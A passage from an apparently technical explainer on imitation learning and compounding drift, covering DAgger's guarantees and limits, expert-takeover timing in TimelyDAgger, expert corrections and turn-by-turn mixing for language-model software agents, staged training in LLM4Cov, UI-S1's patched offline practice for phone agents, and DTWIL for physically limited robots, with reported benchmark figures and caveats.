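Suppose the best single policy is wrong in 1% of the pooled states and $\gamma_N$ is 0.02. Then at least one policy is wrong in at most 3% of the states it visits. With $u=5$ and $T=100$, that policy's total cost is at most 15 above the expert's. The quadratic bound at the same error rate is 300, even though the total cost of the task cannot exceed 100.

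The theorem requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$ and an expert who can recover. If a shove sends the block off the table, no expert can bring it back, so $u$ may be as large as $T$, which makes the bound quadratic in $T$ again. A single policy must also be able to match the expert throughout the pool. Finally, the loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to the policies discussed here, although it still offers guidance.

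Labelling takes a lot of the expert's time. Ten rounds of 20 rollouts with 200 steps each would require the expert to label 40,000 states. A person may also find it awkward to name the right joint velocities for an arm they are not controlling. A program is a more convenient expert. Ross and colleagues used a near-optimal planner to label states in Super Mario Bros., and a human to label steering in a racing game.

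Unlike AWET, DAgger learns from the rollout with the turned block. But the robot still has to make the mistake first, so DAgger offers no physical protection. Like the filter, it can also steer the learner away from a better route. If the learner discovers the straight push, an expert who prefers the curve will label every state along the way with an action that leads back to the curve. A learner with a task reward and a loose filter could still find out that the straight push is faster.

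### When should the expert take over?

Calling the expert only when a detector like those described earlier raises an alarm can reduce the expert's work. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied robots that work alone until the alarm, after which the expert finishes the attempt. Only the expert's part becomes training data, so the timing of the alarm determines what the learner trains on.

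They isolated this effect on a simulated task in which an arm opens a drawer, grasps an object and puts it somewhere else. The object lay in an unfamiliar pose, so the policy had yet to learn the grasp. They then retrained copies of the policy on equal numbers of expert actions, varying when the expert took over. The retrained policy succeeded 42% of the time when the expert took over immediately and 78% when the expert took over at step 80. After an immediate takeover, much of the expert data covers opening the drawer, which the policy could already do.

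A call can also come too late, when the expert must first undo the robot's last movement. TimelyDAgger uses both kinds of bad timing to adjust its alarm threshold. It lowers the threshold if the expert begins by reversing the robot's motion, so that the next call comes earlier, and raises it if the policy would have chosen nearly the same actions as the expert just after the takeover. With a step size of 0.1, each adjustment changes the threshold by about 10%.

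TimelyDAgger gave the highest success rate after retraining in 13 of 15 combinations of task and robot policy. On one cube-stacking task it reached 81%, compared with 49% for the same number of expert actions taken from complete demonstrations. But a program played the expert in these simulations, and the comparison method meant to represent a human supervisor took over when a fixed failure rule applied, so an attentive person might do better. TimelyDAgger also came first when a real robot had to plug in a cable at two new board positions, though the figures come from "selected sequences" of 30 trials.

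Zhao and colleagues also propose a way to judge expert data without retraining the policy. They align each expert recording with a reference recording, much as DTW does, and compute the share of expert actions that belong to the stage where the policy needed help. Within each combination, ranking the four methods by this share gave roughly the same order as ranking them by success rate, with an average rank correlation of 0.72. A ranking of only four methods is coarse, but the alignment compares expert recordings with each other, so it never penalises the learner for taking a new route, as a similarity filter can.

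A DTW filter could also be used to decide when to ask the expert for help. A false alarm would then waste some of the expert's time instead of discarding a good rollout. AWET's fixed half-way check would be a poor trigger, since the agent can need help at any stage.

### Drift in language-model agents

At each turn, a language-model agent that repairs software writes some reasoning and a command, then receives the command's output. The model's next input contains the whole exchange so far, so its own earlier words are part of the state. If it wrongly guesses early on which file contains a bug, that guess stays in the input for the rest of the attempt, even if the agent hasn't changed any code.

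In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far such agents drift, using two students, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, trained to imitate recordings of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model made a total of 50 attempts across ten software-repair problems. Another network converted the history at every turn into a list of 4,096 numbers, and the researchers compared the averages and spreads of the students' lists with those of the expert's. The gap narrowed slightly until about turn 10, widened sharply until turn 30 and then kept growing. Random subsets of the expert's own attempts stayed close to one another throughout, so the length of the histories alone cannot explain the gap. The comparison does not measure how much of the drift was harmful, since a student may also reach a good repair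 by another path.

One remedy, *on-policy expert corrections*, starts each attempt with the student and switches to the expert at a random turn between 0 and 30. The expert receives the student's history, reformatted to look like its own, and is not told that another model wrote it. In one example, the student read files for 29 turns without locating a bug, and the expert then found it, wrote a fix and tested it.

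Because the expert finishes the task, software tests can check the result, which is harder when the expert supplies only single actions. Lauffer and colleagues kept only the attempts that passed the tests and trained the student only on the expert's turns. They note that DAgger's guarantee does not apply here, since the expert's actions determine the states after the expert takes over.

They also removed attempts in which the agent repeated the same action three times in a row or read files for 20 or more consecutive turns. The table shows results for the 32-billion-parameter student on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The student had already trained on 2,000 expert attempts.

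| Additional training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete expert attempts | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 complete expert attempts | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 complete expert attempts | 40.0% |
| Corrections, with training on the student's turns too | 31.8% |
| Corrections, without removing repetitive attempts | 36.4% |

With almost the same number of attempts, replacing a third of the complete ones with corrections led to 20 more solved problems. That is a gain of 4 percentage points, but the standard error of the difference is about 3 points if the two results are independent, so this comparison alone is fairly weak evidence. The smaller student also did better after training with corrections, solving 17% of the problems in another version of the benchmark, up from 13.3%.

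In the last row, the repetition rule removed only 3.6% of the attempts, all of which had passed the tests, yet the score was 3.6 points lower without it. A learner can therefore pick up bad habits even from successful attempts, which matters for filters in general. A DTW filter might well miss repetitive loops, just as it tolerates stalled pushes.

Lauffer and colleagues grouped the corrections by when the switch occurred. Corrections from turns 0 to 6 gave a score of 31%, and those from turns 16 to 30 gave 32.6%. The difference is in the same direction as in the drawer experiment, but it amounts to only eight problems.

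### DAgger for agents, turn by turn

Li and colleagues stayed closer to the original algorithm. At each turn, a random draw decides whether the student or the teacher acts, and the teacher's share of turns falls towards zero during training. The teacher labels every turn, whichever model acts, and the student learns to reproduce the label. Early in training, the teacher's turns keep attempts from failing before they produce much useful data.

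The teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and the students were Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues compared the method with three others:

- *Fine-tuning* clones the teacher's own successful attempts.
- *GRPO* is reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same problem and rewards those that pass the tests.
- *On-policy distillation* lets the student act alone while the teacher scores every token it writes, so it needs access to the teacher's probabilities.

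They also tested a variant that switches once from student to teacher. This is similar to Lauffer and colleagues' corrections, except that the teacher also labels the student's turns. All scores below are for the 466 SWE-bench Verified problems that ran on their system.

| Method | 4-billion student | 8-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
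| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Single switch | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Turn-by-turn mixing scored highest with both students. It solved 18 more problems than distillation with the smaller student and 17 more with the larger, though chance could explain either lead on its own. Its 6.4-point lead over fine-tuning with the larger student is less likely to be due to chance. The comparison with GRPO is weaker evidence, because GRPO trained on 293 problems while the other methods used 2,338. These scores can't be compared with the 40.0% above, which came from a much larger student, a different expert and different software for running the agent.

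Li and colleagues also measured drift more directly than by comparing histories. They computed the KL divergence from the smaller student's next-token probabilities to the teacher's in states the student visited. With fine-tuning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With either kind of mixing, it stayed near 0.10. So further training on the expert's states made the student match the teacher less closely in its own states, which is the failure DAgger was designed to prevent.

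### Should the old data stay in the pool?

DAgger trains on everything it collects. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM4Cov* that this can dilute the most useful data. Their agent writes programs that test chip designs, and a simulator measures coverage, which is how much of the design each program exercises. The student wrote several drafts, the teacher mainly revised the worst ones, and only revisions that improved coverage became training data. With the same simulator budget, the student learned more from revisions of its own drafts than from revisions of the teacher's drafts.

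Training in stages, with each stage starting from the previous model and using only the newest data, beat training one model on the pooled data. Staged training gives up the no-regret argument, which relies on fitting the whole pool. Pooling the data, as DAgger does, may work better when the policy must keep handling every state it has met, and staging may work better when the learner no longer makes its early mistakes.

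The student also outperformed its teacher, passing on 67.0% of designs after training on the teacher's revisions, compared with 63.9% for the teacher. A further stage of training on its own revisions raised the student's pass rate to 69.2%. An imitator can therefore exceed its expert when an independent check selects the best of the expert's answers, but a robot arm rarely has such a check for each correction.

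### Simulating practice from recordings

Sometimes the expert is no longer available and only recordings remain. In *UI-S1*, Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025) used recorded expert sessions instead of a live phone to train an agent that operates a phone from screenshots. At each step, the agent writes its reasoning and chooses an action, such as tapping a button. If the action matches the expert's, the agent receives the next recorded screenshot. Its own reasoning and actions stay in its history, as they would in real use.

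If the agent's action does not match the expert's, the recording contains no screenshot of what would have happened, so the session would have to end. This is about as strict as a similarity filter can be, and it leaves little data for the later steps. An agent that matches the expert 80% of the time has only a 13% chance of reaching the tenth step of a session. The *patch* step repairs a mismatch by putting the expert's action into the history and continuing the session. Allowing one repair raises that chance to 44%.

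An action's reward includes discounted rewards from later steps, up to and including the next mismatch, so actions that lead to long runs of matches get more credit. A discount factor of 0.5 worked best, and ignoring future steps worked worst.

Lu and colleagues tried three ways of handling the reasoning that should accompany a repaired action: leaving it blank, having the agent write it, or having another model write it. The table shows success rates on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks on a live simulated phone, after training on 1,000 examples.

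| Repairs allowed per session | Blank | Written by the agent | Written by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| One | 34.0% | 31.4% | 24.6% |
| Two | 33.9% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| Unlimited | 34.5% | 32.8% | 24.0% |

The first blank repair gained 4 points, or about five tasks. A gain that small could be luck, but one blank repair also helped with 200 examples (from 21.0% to 24.0%) and with 500 (from 27.2% to 29.1%). Reasoning from another model made the agent worse. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in style, so a repair can itself introduce a distribution shift.

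The final version, with one blank repair, combined ordinary cloning with this simulated practice. It scored 34.0%, compared with 21.7% for cloning alone and 14.9% for the model before training. The abstract reports a smaller gain of 12 points because it measures from a published score of 22.0% for the same base model.

The method covers only part of the drift. The agent practises with its own words in the history, but every screenshot comes from the expert's session, so it never practises recovering from a mistake such as opening the wrong app. It also gets no credit for a different sequence of taps that would have completed the task. Still, the history seems to matter a great deal. Lu and colleagues scored several models on recorded sessions, keeping each model's own history and stopping at the first mismatch with the expert's actions. These scores explained 93% of the variation in AndroidWorld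 results, while a standard test that supplies the expert's history explained 47%.

### Demonstrations that the learner cannot follow

More answers from the expert do not help if the learner's motors are too weak to carry them out. Yeh and colleagues rewrite the demonstrations for such a learner. The usual shortcut, replacing each impossible action with the nearest possible one, leaves the robot a little short at every step, and the errors compound. In a maze, for example, a weak robot that copies a strong one turns too late and hits the wall.

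Their method, DTWIL, uses a planner to build a substitute for each demonstration. The planner works much like POIR's, replanning after every action with a learned model of the physics, but it considers only actions within the learner's limits and scores each predicted trajectory by the DTW distance between its states and the next segment of the demonstration.

The planner moves on to the next part of the demonstration only when the alignment shows that the robot has caught up, so a weak robot can take three steps where the expert took one. The computer repeats the process and keeps the closest substitute for each demonstration, and the learner then clones the substitutes. The method requires practice in the environment, up to 50,000 steps in the experiments, but no further help from the expert.

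On Hopper with a limit on motor power, cloning the original demonstrations gave an average return of 1,234, and cloning the substitutes gave 2,874. With the earlier comparison's limit on each motor command, cloning the originals gave 2,205, well below DTWIL's 2,845. The gains were smaller in the maze, from 0.61 to 0.77 with one limit and from 0.81 to 0.87 with another.

The substitutes would also make better reference trajectories for a similarity filter. Even a weak learner's best possible rollout may differ too much from the originals to pass the filter, and a threshold loose enough to accept it would also accept many worse ones.

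Across eight combinations of task and limit, DTWIL stayed closer to the demonstrations by DTW distance than all eight other imitation methods in the main comparison, but it did not always earn the highest return. In one version of a table-wiping task with an arm, DTWIL had a distance of 9.6 and a return of 70, while a method that infers the expert's actions from recorded states had a distance of 22.9 and a return of 91.
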